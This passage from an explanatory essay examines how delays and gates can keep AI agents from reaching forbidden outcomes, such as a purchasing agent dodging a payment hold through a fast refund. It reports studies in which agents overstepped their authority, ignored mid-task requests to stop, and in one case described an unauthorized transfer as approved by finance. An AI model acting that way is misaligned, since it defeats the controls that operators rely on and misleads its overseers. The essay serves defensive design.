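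In the simulated environment, agents can take the forbidden action but always have a permitted way to finish, so the results reflect what they choose to do. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three *harnesses*, the software that turns a model into an agent. These 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs, and agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3.

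The 19.2% figure shows that agents often fail to respect limits that nothing enforces. It is not an estimate of q, because many of the forbidden actions were unnecessary extras, like the forum reply, rather than other ways to reach a delayed outcome.

Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how often agents completed tasks and how often they overstepped across the 24 configurations (r = 0.00, p = 0.99). This is weak evidence that more capable agents are no more prone to circumvention, because completion rates varied so little that the data were unlikely to reveal a relationship. Nineteen configurations completed between 93% and 97% of the tasks, and the other five all used the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

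Among the nineteen, agents that were about equally good at the tasks overstepped at rates from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no overall difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell by about 3 percentage points at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose by about as much.

An agent's skill at finding routes also seems to be a poor predictor of whether it will use forbidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led *PlanBench-XL* when no tools were blocked, took the shortcut in 16.7% of its runs in tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. GPT-5.5, which often adapted when researchers disabled its earlier solutions, never took it. Capability gives an agent more fast routes, which raises u, but it may raise or lower q, depending on how developers train the model.

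Agents that ask the user seem more likely to stay within the limits. The overstepping rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent asked before completing the task and 21.6% in the rest. Adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent asked. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this as proof that asking helps, since an agent inclined to ask may be more careful anyway. Their simulated user also refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, which a busy manager might not do.

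The timing of the questions also matters, because the finance staff can't stop a refund if they are asked only after it has gone out. In 313 runs the agent both overstepped and asked the user something, and in 214 of these it asked only after it had first overstepped.

### Retries and substitutes

An agent that meets a refusal can try again without doing anything wrong. A *lawful retry* repeats the refused action after the agent has met the missing requirement. A substitute route leaves the requirement unmet. For the 24-hour hold on payments, the difference looks like this:

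| What the agent does next | Do staff get their two hours? |
|---|---|
| Waits 24 hours, then releases the payment | Yes |
| Resubmits the same payment every few minutes | Yes, if each request still has to wait |
| Asks finance to release the payment early | Finance decides when it has reviewed the payment |
| Issues a refund that takes 40 minutes | No |

Using another method is not always harmful. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under security restrictions that nobody had told the agents about. For 32 tasks, the researchers had to write a new solution because the standard one no longer worked. An agent that found such a solution did what its user wanted, because the restrictions applied to the means (network access, protected files and administrator powers). The hold on payments is meant to delay the outcome, so paying by another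 route does not comply with it.

Lawful retries were uncommon in *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which placed a checker between five Qwen models and their customer-service tools. When the checker refused calls without explanation, the agents made 983 blocked calls while attempting 620 different actions. They later met the requirement and completed 34 of these actions (5.5%). When the checker also returned the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, blocked calls fell to 719 and completed actions rose to 48 of 526 (9.1%). Many of the other actions could not be retried lawfully because the policy prohibited them altogether.

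The agent's report may not reveal which of these things it did. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that one agent described an unauthorized transfer as approved by finance. When an essential tool fails, *AgentAbstain* counts it as proper restraint if the agent says which parts of the result are unreliable, but not if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete.

### Requests to stop

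*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents obey a plain request. The agents had working credentials for a server and a harmless task, such as checking disk space. When they connected, a notice told AI agents to disconnect and inform their operator. Four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs (82.5%), with rates from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, mostly failed to engage with the notice.

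A request to halt in the middle of a task worked less well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. When the request appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time and finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been the least compliant of the four models at the start of a task, stopped in 16 of 20 runs. A model's behavior at one point in a task is therefore a poor guide to its behavior at another. The purchasing agent will usually reach the hold late, when it has chosen a supplier and only the payment remains, so the mid-task results are probably more relevant.

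Munirathinam also tested a notice asking agents to slow down, which had no measurable effect. This is weak evidence against delays because the agents had little to slow down in this task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, used a single command in 19 of 20 runs with or without the notice. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 also stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs in a further test.

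When a search tool refuses to return results, an agent can turn to answering from the model's own memory. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the passages that answered certain questions from a Wikipedia index and had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 then admitted to not knowing the answer 83.7% of the time, compared with 24.4% with an ordinary search tool.

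For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from memory instead, and were right on 39% of the questions. Nobody had forbidden this, but a gate on the search tool cannot stop it. Another model, Search-R1, searched more and then answered anyway, often reporting findings that no search had returned.

The wording of the refusal made a large difference for some models. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised Haiku's share from 57% to 81%. Sonnet and Opus responded better to an instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts). Even then, they admitted not knowing just 17.3% of the time.

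### Relying on disposition or on gates

Training can improve disposition, but not every kind of safety training does. When Yang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests, one model's harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at over-privileged tool use worked much better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with almost no loss of general ability.

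A company that can't retrain its model can still improve the messages it gives the model. In a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Adding a policy reminder reduced this to 4 of 18, as did adding an approved way to report the obstacle. The company should probably tell the agent why payments are on hold, when the hold ends and whom to contact.

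Testing the agent on the company's own tasks should also help, because failures seem to concentrate in particular combinations of agent and task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times in every configuration. Agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of runs. If every run independently had that chance of success, 43% of the combinations would have succeeded all three times, but 63.6% did.

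Such testing can't easily show that q is close to zero. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in its 21 runs with the official procedure blocked. But even if those runs were independent and typical of real work, a true rate of 13% would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a shortcut, and the company would have to repeat them after changing the model. It might also have to repeat them after changing the harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third.

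More seriously, whatever causes a mistaken payment may also cause the agent to switch routes. An agent that wrongly believes a supplier will cut off deliveries today has a reason both to pay and to avoid waiting. A malicious instruction hidden in an invoice could cause both errors. An agent that waits out the hold on ordinary payments might therefore switch routes for the very payments the hold is meant to catch.

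A gate doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to wait. When Munirathinam had the harness end the run on a halt signal, all 120 runs stopped, while the same six models stopped on their own in 28 of 120. But a gate stops only the actions that pass through it, so the coverage requirement still applies. Sankar and colleagues' guarantee likewise holds only if every consequential call goes through the checker.

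Making the agent less inclined to switch routes and slowing the substitute routes have effects that multiply, which is the best reason to do both. Suppose an agent attempts five mistaken payments a month, switches routes 17.6% of the time and can always use the fast refund. Nearly one mistaken payment a month then gets through before staff can respond. An agent less inclined to switch, with a rate of 2%, would let one through every ten months. If the company also slowed refunds, so that a switching agent found a fast route only a tenth of the time, one would get through about every eight years. That estimate assumes that the extra hold leaves the switching rate at 2%, which is worth checking because GPT-5.2 used broad tools more after each failure.

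## Delaying actions one by one

A company that wants to slow refunds as well as payments needs a second action-level gate, and it can add more gates as it finds more fast routes. Whether this achieves coverage depends on which actions the gates can intercept and on how staff respond. A hold is useful only if someone acts on the alert, and alerts soon become routine.

### From a proposed call to a decision

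To move money, a language model writes a proposed call that names a tool and gives details such as the amount and the payee, and other software runs it. Before the call runs, an action-level gate applies the rule for that kind of call and allows, holds or refuses it. In the purchasing example, the rule for the payment tool holds each call for 24 hours, while refunds have no rule and run at once.

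Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working gate for a coding agent. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second language model that judges whether the user has authorized them. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs toward blocking, then reconsiders anything it flagged in a slower second pass.

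On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. The second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can try something else, but the system brings in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A company could delay actions in the same way by replacing the refusal with a hold.

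None of this helps if some calls never reach the gate. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *complete mediation*, which requires a system to check every access to every object. They were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority behind it may have changed. A setting that always allows payments to a certain supplier reuses an earlier check in this way, and it goes out of date if the supplier's account changes hands.

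Complete mediation is harder with agents than with ordinary programs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a single call can affect other tools, other agents and outside services. An action can also sit in a queue after its approval has lapsed. A 24-hour hold creates such a queue, so the company should check a payment again when it releases the money.

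### What a gate can enforce

When a gate decides on a call, it has a record of the agent's past actions and the one it is about to take, but not of what will happen next. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies software can enforce under that limitation if it monitors a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. The monitor must judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs. It cannot allow a violation because later steps might correct it, and every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens.

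"No payment leaves within 24 hours of the request" is a safety property. "Staff eventually review every payment" is not, because staff could still review an outstanding payment later. "Staff review every payment within 24 hours" is a safety property, since a missed deadline cannot be undone. But no monitor can enforce it, because the deadline passes even if the monitor halts the agent.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this difficulty by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. For example, a monitor can block logins for three units of time after a failure, but it cannot ensure that a delivery follows each request within three units. Software can therefore guarantee a minimum wait, but not that someone acts before a deadline. The hold on payments gives staff 24 hours to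 review a payment but doesn't guarantee that they look at it. To guarantee a review, the company would have to hold the payment until someone approved it, which would turn the delay into an approval requirement.

Control theorists had already drawn a similar distinction in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), survey a theory of systems that move from one state to another through separate events, such as factories and communication networks. A supervisor can disable some of these events, the *controllable* ones, and has to accept the rest. For a supervisor to keep a system within a set of permitted sequences, the set has to meet this condition:

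for every permitted sequence s and every uncontrollable event u, if u can follow s, then s followed by u is also permitted

A supervisor can keep a bad state out of reach only if no uncontrollable event leads to it from a permitted state. One of the survey's examples is a machine that can be idle, working or down. If a supervisor can prevent the machine from starting but not from breaking down, it can rule out a breakdown only by never letting the machine start.

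This condition helps the designer place the company's gates. If the company cannot recall a standing order once the bank has the new instructions, the bank's payment is an uncontrollable event, so the company has to hold the change to the order before the bank receives it. Similarly, if the company's gates do not cover payments by the second agent, the company has to hold the first agent's request. Whenever an uncontrollable event leads to a forbidden state, the state before it becomes forbidden too, and the designer works backward until reaching an event that a gate can prevent.

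Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, define the *execution boundary* as the last point at which a system can deny an action. Their design, from a Chinese security company, ties each permission to one exact action in its final form and lets the agent use it once. In each of 100 trials with simulated transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. A 24-hour hold needs the same single-use limit, or an agent could wait once and then pay several times. Wu and colleagues note that their design cannot ensure that every route passes through the boundary, because that depends on how a company sets up its systems.

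### Deny-lists and allow-lists

A gate with a *deny-list* stops only the calls on the list, while a gate with an *allow-list* runs only the calls on the list. The company's hold on payments is a deny-list with a single entry. If the agent finds that it can also pay suppliers by prepaid card, that route stays open until someone adds it to the deny-list, whereas an allow-list would have stopped it from the start.

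Saltzer and Schroeder recommend basing access on permission because users soon complain if a harmless call is missing from an allow-list, while nobody may notice that a harmful call is missing from a deny-list until it does damage. An allow-list also makes coverage easier to check, because the defender needs to examine only the listed calls and the ways they can combine, instead of everything the agent might think of.

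This advantage disappears if the entries are too broad. An entry that lets an agent run any program can restore most of the routes that the list was meant to close. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permitted almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, although Anthropic admits that its list of them is bound to be incomplete.

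Narrow allow-lists have the opposite problem of blocking legitimate work whenever the agent needs something that nobody listed. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested agents on 97 banking tasks that required verifying a customer's identity before changing any records. In one version, a program tracked the conversation's phase and permitted only the actions listed for that phase. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the share of tasks solved fell from 46.2% to 20.0%. The lists may not account for the whole drop, because this version also gave the model extra instructions in each phase and sometimes misjudged the phase.

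Allow-lists also need upkeep. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects had written for coding agents. It found 1,127 rules that software could in principle check against an agent's actions or files, but only 26.4% of them contained all the details needed for the check. The others depended on facts about the project or the task. A rule to run the full test suite, for example, does not specify which command does that. A company that allowed payments only to "established suppliers" would likewise have to keep a current list of them.

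A gate that blocks everything prevents all violations but also all useful work. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define the aim as getting the most useful work from a group of agents while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget. A strict gate loses less useful work if it delays actions instead of refusing them. If the company holds unlisted calls for a day, for example, a harmless call still goes through, though late.

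### Sequences of permitted calls

Some violations consist of steps that are harmless on their own. In Kaptein and colleagues' example, an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the organization. Agents have good reasons to do either, but doing both may send confidential data to an outsider. A rule applied to one step at a time can only permit both steps or forbid one of them altogether.

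Their proposal is to judge each step in light of the path that led to it. They write a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, P is the list of steps the agent has taken so far, s is the step it now proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organization's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step violates the policy. The ordinary access control described earlier uses only A and the type of step, and returns only 0 or 1.

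One of their sample policies scores any message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has read, as a share of the maximum. If the agent had read data at level 3 on a scale of 5, the email would score 0.6. When several policies apply, the combined score is

v = 1 − the product of (1 − π) over all the policies

If another policy gave the same email a score of 0.5, the combined score would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The organization then decides which scores lead to a hold or a refusal. The formula treats the policies as independent, so it overstates the risk when two scores reflect the same fact.

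The shared record is important for the request to the second agent because each agent may stay within its own permissions while the two together do something that neither should. A gate that keeps a separate history for each agent would not detect this.

Path policies can also make holds less disruptive. The company could hold refunds only when the agent has changed the supplier's bank details in the past day, so other refunds would still clear in 40 minutes. But this rule would reduce coverage, because it would not hold a mistaken refund sent to the existing details.

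Such rules need little memory. Schneider describes a monitor that forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, one for before the first read and one for after. Defining what counts as sending is harder, because a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the definition has to include them all. A path policy can therefore recognize harmful combinations of known actions, but it still depends on a complete list of those actions.

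In the projects that Zheng and colleagues studied, only 16% of policies, such as a rule to run the tests before saving a change to the code, depended on more than one event, but 81% of the projects had at least one such policy.

### Where to put the gate

Designers can place controls at several levels, and each level gives access to different information.

| Level | What a control there can observe | What it cannot do |
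|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's request and the conversation | Stop an action that the model takes anyway |
| Tool call | The tool's name and details such as the amount and payee | Follow what happens once the tool is running |
| Operating system | Programs, files and connections on the machine, whichever tool started them | Tell what an action is for, or follow it onto other machines |
| Network | Traffic between the machine and the outside | Detect changes within the machine, or read encrypted content |

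Controls close to the model have more information about what an action means, but they cover fewer of the ways it can happen than controls close to the machine do. For the purchasing agent, the operating system might record only that a program connected to the bank, which could be either to make a payment or to request a statement. A gate on the payment tool receives the amount and the payee, but it covers only that tool. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat controls at different levels as complementary.

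Lim and colleagues compared written instructions with a gate on the tools. Given files explaining the correct procedure, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a change before verifying the customer in 15.6% of tasks, down from 41.7%. It also solved fewer tasks, 15.6% instead of 25.0%. Models that already followed the rule in nearly every task did not improve significantly.

The researchers then tested a gate on the tools with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. If the model tried to change records before successfully verifying the customer, the gate intercepted the call and returned a request to verify the customer first. None of the 467 calls that changed records ran before verification. Without the gate, the model had broken the rule in 4 of 93 tasks (4.3%).

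The zero is unsurprising, because the gate was built to make such calls impossible. But the agent also still solved 49.0% of its tasks, about the same as the 46.2% it solved without the gate. The version with a list of actions for each phase broke the rule in 4.4% of tasks, because a change could go through whenever the program misjudged the phase. One precise condition on the relevant tools was therefore safer and less disruptive than a broad restriction on everything the agent did. However, the gate raised the cost per task from $0.009 to $0.022, and the researchers tested it with only one model, which was given all the documents it needed.

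Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane, which works at the level of the operating system and follows an agent's effects into the other programs that the agent starts. They tested it on 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, they prepared two runs that complied and three that violated it, including some that caused the prohibited effect indirectly. They counted a violation as resolved if a language model judged that the agent ended up complying.

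| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model checking each call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to each call | 38 | 28 |
| Data tracking at the level of tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane with bare refusals | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 18 |

Zheng and colleagues summarize this as ActPlane resolving 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations. The higher figure compares ActPlane with a version of itself that gave no explanations. The ratio is between 2.0 and 2.3 against the three other systems.

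The two versions of ActPlane detected almost the same share of violations, 77.2% with explanations and 75.4% without. Nearly all of the difference between them came from how agents reacted to a refusal. Agents complied after 97.7% of detections when they received an explanation, and after 31.4% when they did not. ActPlane's advantage over the systems that check tool calls came mainly from indirect violations, which those systems rarely caught.

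ActPlane added little computing time, and a company that already holds payments for 24 hours would not notice it. With 32 rules in force, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time for a typical series of agent actions and 6.5% to the time for a much heavier job, compiling the core of the Linux operating system. With 100 rules, it added less than 8.4%.

Writing the rules was harder than enforcing them. ActPlane missed or failed to resolve 28 violations. After a language model revised the rules using evidence from those failures, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 correctly, which shows that the rules can express the missing cases. But the revision relied on examples of failures, and a company may get such examples only after its agent has used a route that the rules left out. ActPlane also does not catch a different operation with the same effect as the one a rule describes, so it reduces the problem of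 substitute routes without removing it.

### Whether anyone reads the prompts

Many action-level gates rely on a person to approve or refuse each action, and people approve nearly everything. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. This does not prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, since most of the commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do refuse some requests, but disagreeing with a plan is different from spotting a dangerous command.

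Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester worked on coding tasks with the agent, and one permission prompt during the session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

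Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Having less to lose could explain why they caught so few dangerous commands overall. It explains the decline during a session less convincingly, because the testers had little to lose at the beginning too. Even before many prompts had piled up, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command, so asking less often would not be enough.

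The prompt's content probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it gave the command but not its effect on the files. A finance clerk would likewise struggle to judge an alert that gave only a transaction code, and would find it much easier if the alert named the supplier, the amount and the recent change to the bank details.

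In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use these agents similarly describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they are short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. Any gate that learns from past decisions could therefore stop requesting approval because a tired reviewer kept granting it.

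More review can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a gate should treat human attention as limited, and that sending only some actions for review is safest. The testers' figures show how this could happen. Suppose one gate sends every action to a tired reviewer who catches 5% of the dangerous ones. Another gate sends only the riskiest actions, which include 70% of the dangerous ones, to a fresher reviewer who catches 17% of those. The selective gate stops about 12% of all dangerous actions, more than twice as many as the other.

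Under a delay, staff need to act only on the payments they want to stop, but they still have to recognize them. The monitor described earlier flags 90% of mistaken payments. If staff recognized only 13.6% of those flagged mistakes instead of two-thirds, the probability of detection would fall from 60% to about 12%, and a longer hold would not change that. Finance staff with two hours to look into a payment should do better than a programmer who wants to get on with the job. But each action-level gate the company adds will also send them alerts about ordinary refunds and routine changes to standing orders, which will take up some of the same two hours.

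## Delaying the last step that all routes share

The simplest outcome-level gate is a single hold at the point where money leaves the company. A payment, a refund, a changed standing order and a purchase by the second agent may all end with the company's bank paying the supplier. If they do, settlement at the bank is a *shared last step*, a step that every route to the outcome must pass through, and one hold there can replace separate gates on the four actions.

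Delaying the last step that all routes share makes coverage easier to establish. Suppose the bank holds the payment for a time h and alerts the finance staff when the hold begins. On every route, the money leaves at least h after the alert, so coverage holds when h ≥ T. This condition no longer depends on R, the set of usable routes. A two-hour hold gives the staff the two hours they need on all four routes, and on any route the agent discovers after an upgrade, if that route also ends at the bank. The agent's speed and willingness to wait make no difference.

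But the company needs to be sure that all the routes settle at the bank, and some may not. A card processor might fund refunds from takings it has not yet passed on, so no payment leaves the bank account. The second agent might spend from an account at another bank. Spending on a prepaid card is even harder to delay at the bank, because the money left the account when someone loaded the card, perhaps weeks before anyone chose a supplier. If refunds bypass the bank, the earliest payment takes 40 minutes however long the settlement hold lasts, so the company needs a second gate at the processor, as Menger's theorem implies.

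An agent that can shorten the hold or approve an early release can also escape the wait, even if it still goes through the bank. Changes to the hold therefore need their own delay, as in OpenZeppelin's timelock.

### Waits attached to a coin

A bitcoin is an entry in a public ledger, and the only way to spend it is with a transaction that meets the network's rules. *Bitcoin Covenants* (Möser, Eyal and Sirer, 2016) proposed adding *covenants* to those rules. A covenant restricts which transactions can later spend a coin. One use is a *vault*, which makes its owner wait before withdrawing money.

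Hacking Distributed's *How to implement secure bitcoin vaults* (2016) describes a vault with two keys. Spending with the vault key starts a preset waiting period, during which the owner can use the recovery key to rescue the money. *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* explains that such a withdrawal first turns the vaulted coin into an intermediate coin with a time lock. Until the lock expires, the owner can send that coin to a safer place. The owner can also pay a service called a *watchtower* to check the ledger for withdrawals the owner did not make.

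Any attempt to withdraw the coin therefore starts the wait, and the network enforces it. Because the wait is attached to the coin, it applies whichever program someone uses with the key. If it were only a setting in the owner's wallet software, a thief with a copy of the key could avoid it by using different software. Hacking Distributed points out that the design may also discourage theft, because a thief who expects to lose the money during the wait has less reason to steal the key.

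The vault does not protect coins held outside it or coins that have already completed the wait. A withdrawal that nobody notices will also go through. A thief who also steals the recovery key can interfere with the rescue, so the owner has to store the two keys separately.

Owners can imitate a covenant without new rules by signing the one permitted transaction in advance and then deleting the key so that nobody can sign another. But this fixes the details of a withdrawal long before the owner needs it. *Why bitcoin needs covenants*, from Casa, a company that helps people store bitcoin, reports more than 15 covenant proposals over about a decade and describes preparing large sets of transactions in advance as impractical for users. One later proposal, OP_VAULT, would let the owner withdraw part of the money and choose the destination when withdrawing it. It would delay transfers to an everyday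 wallet but allow immediate transfers to the recovery wallet. This difference is sensible because delaying transfers to the recovery wallet would only slow the rescue.

### Holds on rapid outflows

Banks can put a delay on an account in much the same way. Seven major retail banks in Singapore have done so since 15 October 2025, under the rules in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). The rules cover personal accounts with a balance of at least S$50,000. When a digital transfer, together with withdrawals over the past 24 hours, would take out more than half the balance, the bank holds that transfer and every later one for 24 hours, or rejects them.

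For example, a customer with S$80,000 might transfer S$30,000 and, an hour later, another S$15,000. The bank stops the second transfer because it brings the total to S$45,000. The first S$30,000 has already gone, so the rule limits the loss but does not prevent it.

The customer gets a notice at once. A held transfer goes ahead after 24 hours unless the customer cancels it. A rejected transfer goes ahead only if the customer verifies it with the bank and submits it again, so rejection is an approval requirement rather than a delay. Under the official framework, a bank must either block the transfer until the customer confirms it or notify the customer and hold it for at least 24 hours, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Banks to have real time fraud detection from mid 2025*.

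The safeguard leaves several routes open. It does not apply to cash withdrawals at branches and ATMs, recurring standing instructions, recurring direct debits (known locally as GIRO) or payments to billers the bank recognizes. The banks also apply the 50% threshold to each account separately, according to *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025), the association's answers to customers. This rule therefore does not protect someone with S$40,000 in each of two accounts, although the banks run other fraud checks on smaller accounts.

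The banks have refused to open some further routes. Customers can't approve a transfer or a payee in advance, and OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* says the bank's customers cannot opt out. One customer suggested exempting transfers to a person's own accounts at other banks. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, replied that some scams move money between the victim's own accounts before it disappears, and that a bank cannot check who owns an account at another bank. The exemption would have been convenient for honest customers, but it would also have given scammers a substitute route that the bank could not distinguish from ordinary use.

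Holding money before it leaves an account is more useful than trying to recover it afterward. Gan (2026), in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*, notes that recalls may fail because scammers move funds quickly between many accounts. It is less clear how much the new hold has reduced losses. The association credits its members' security measures with averting S$78 million of losses in the first seven months of 2025, but the hold began after that.

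### Outcomes reached in small parts

The Singapore rule adds up a day's withdrawals because an account can empty through many transfers that each look ordinary. The purchasing company has the same problem. If it held only payments above $10,000, ten payments of $4,000 would go through without a hold. It can instead use a limit M on the total over a period W:

hold a payment if it would bring the total paid in the past W above M

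If M is $10,000 and W is 24 hours, two payments of $4,000 go through, and the third is held because it would raise the total to $12,000.

The total should cover the previous 24 hours at all times. If it reset at midnight, the agent could pay $8,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $8,000 at 12:10 a.m., for a total of $16,000 in 20 minutes. A rolling total would stop the second payment.

Even a rolling total limits only the speed of the loss. The agent could pay $10,000 every 24 hours without a hold, which comes to $300,000 over 30 days. A second limit over a longer period, such as $50,000 in 30 days, would trigger a hold on that slower outflow. Under either limit, up to M can leave before the hold starts. The hold covers the outcome "more than M has left within W" but not "some money has left", so M should be an amount the company can afford to lose without warning.

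The company also has to decide whose payments to count together. Separate totals for each agent would miss purchases split between the first and second agents, and separate totals for each supplier would miss payments to two suppliers with the same owner. A single total for the whole account avoids both problems but would delay more legitimate payments. Any visible limit may also encourage an agent to act just before reaching it, as with the spending threshold described earlier.

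### Working on a copy

A coding agent's file changes can also share a last step. Under *staged execution*, the agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the real files only when the system *commits* them. The agent can edit, delete and test in any order and with any commands, and one gate on the commit covers all the resulting changes.

The system in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) creates a working copy in under 350 microseconds and commits a small change in under a millisecond. It does so by sharing the original files until the agent alters them.

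Actions that affect things outside the copy, such as sending an email, need separate treatment because they can't be tested on the copy. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts such actions in an outbox. When the agent requests to send a message, Cordon stores the message and records which earlier results went into it. At the end of the task, it checks the file changes and the waiting messages together, then releases them, discards them or leaves the decision to a person.

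In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the summary may include the key. In another, a cleanup command stays inside the folder where the agent may work but would delete far more files than the policy allows. Cordon counts the deletions before any take effect. The company needs the same kind of total for payments, but a separate count for each task would miss deletions spread over several tasks.

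Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a policy violation. An unprotected agent committed the violation every time. Stand-ins for existing defenses, such as checks on single tool calls, stopped 14 of the 45 before the commit, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around violations that can be seen only by considering several steps together, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. On two standard tests of harmless work, agents solved about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

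Some effects are hard to delay because the agent needs their results to continue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats actions according to whether they are reversible. In its example, a travel agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately and cancels them if the task fails, but it holds the email, which is irreversible, until the commit.

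The researchers made 500 attempts to send emails that should never have gone out, in tasks that failed or that the system abandoned. Atomix released none of them, while a system that sent emails immediately and tried to compensate afterward released 400. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in a parallel test where sending was correct, so it was not blocking every email. Two other methods that hold irreversible actions did equally well, which suggests that holding the action matters more than the rest of the design.

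The classification must be correct. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the emails, Atomix released 300 of the 500. A company could easily make a similar mistake by labeling refunds reversible because a supplier can in principle return the money. Atomix would then issue each refund at once and try to recover the money later.

Cordon commits when its checks succeed, and Atomix commits when earlier work on the same resources has finished. Neither requires a fixed wait, so the company would have to add its 24-hour hold as a further condition. During the hold, staff or an automated check could cancel the whole batch, which would make the system discard the copy and the waiting messages.

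Both systems control only the tools connected to them, so they don't cover anything the agent can do outside the staged environment. *DeltaBox* (2026), another system for undoing an agent's work, restores files and running programs inside its *sandbox*, the enclosed environment where the agent operates, but cannot undo a change to a database elsewhere. The outside service has to cooperate, for instance by delaying the change itself. The purchasing agent's payments are all changes to an outside service. The agent could prepare a payment safely in a copy of the company's records, but only a gate on the bank's side, or on every connection to the bank, would hold the payment.

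### What a hold costs

The number of items waiting in a hold follows from *Little's law*, a result from the study of queues:

average number waiting = average arrivals per unit of time × average wait

The law applies to long-run averages, even if items arrive unevenly, as long as the backlog does not keep growing. If the company makes 200 payments a day and holds each for a day, an average of 200 payments are waiting.

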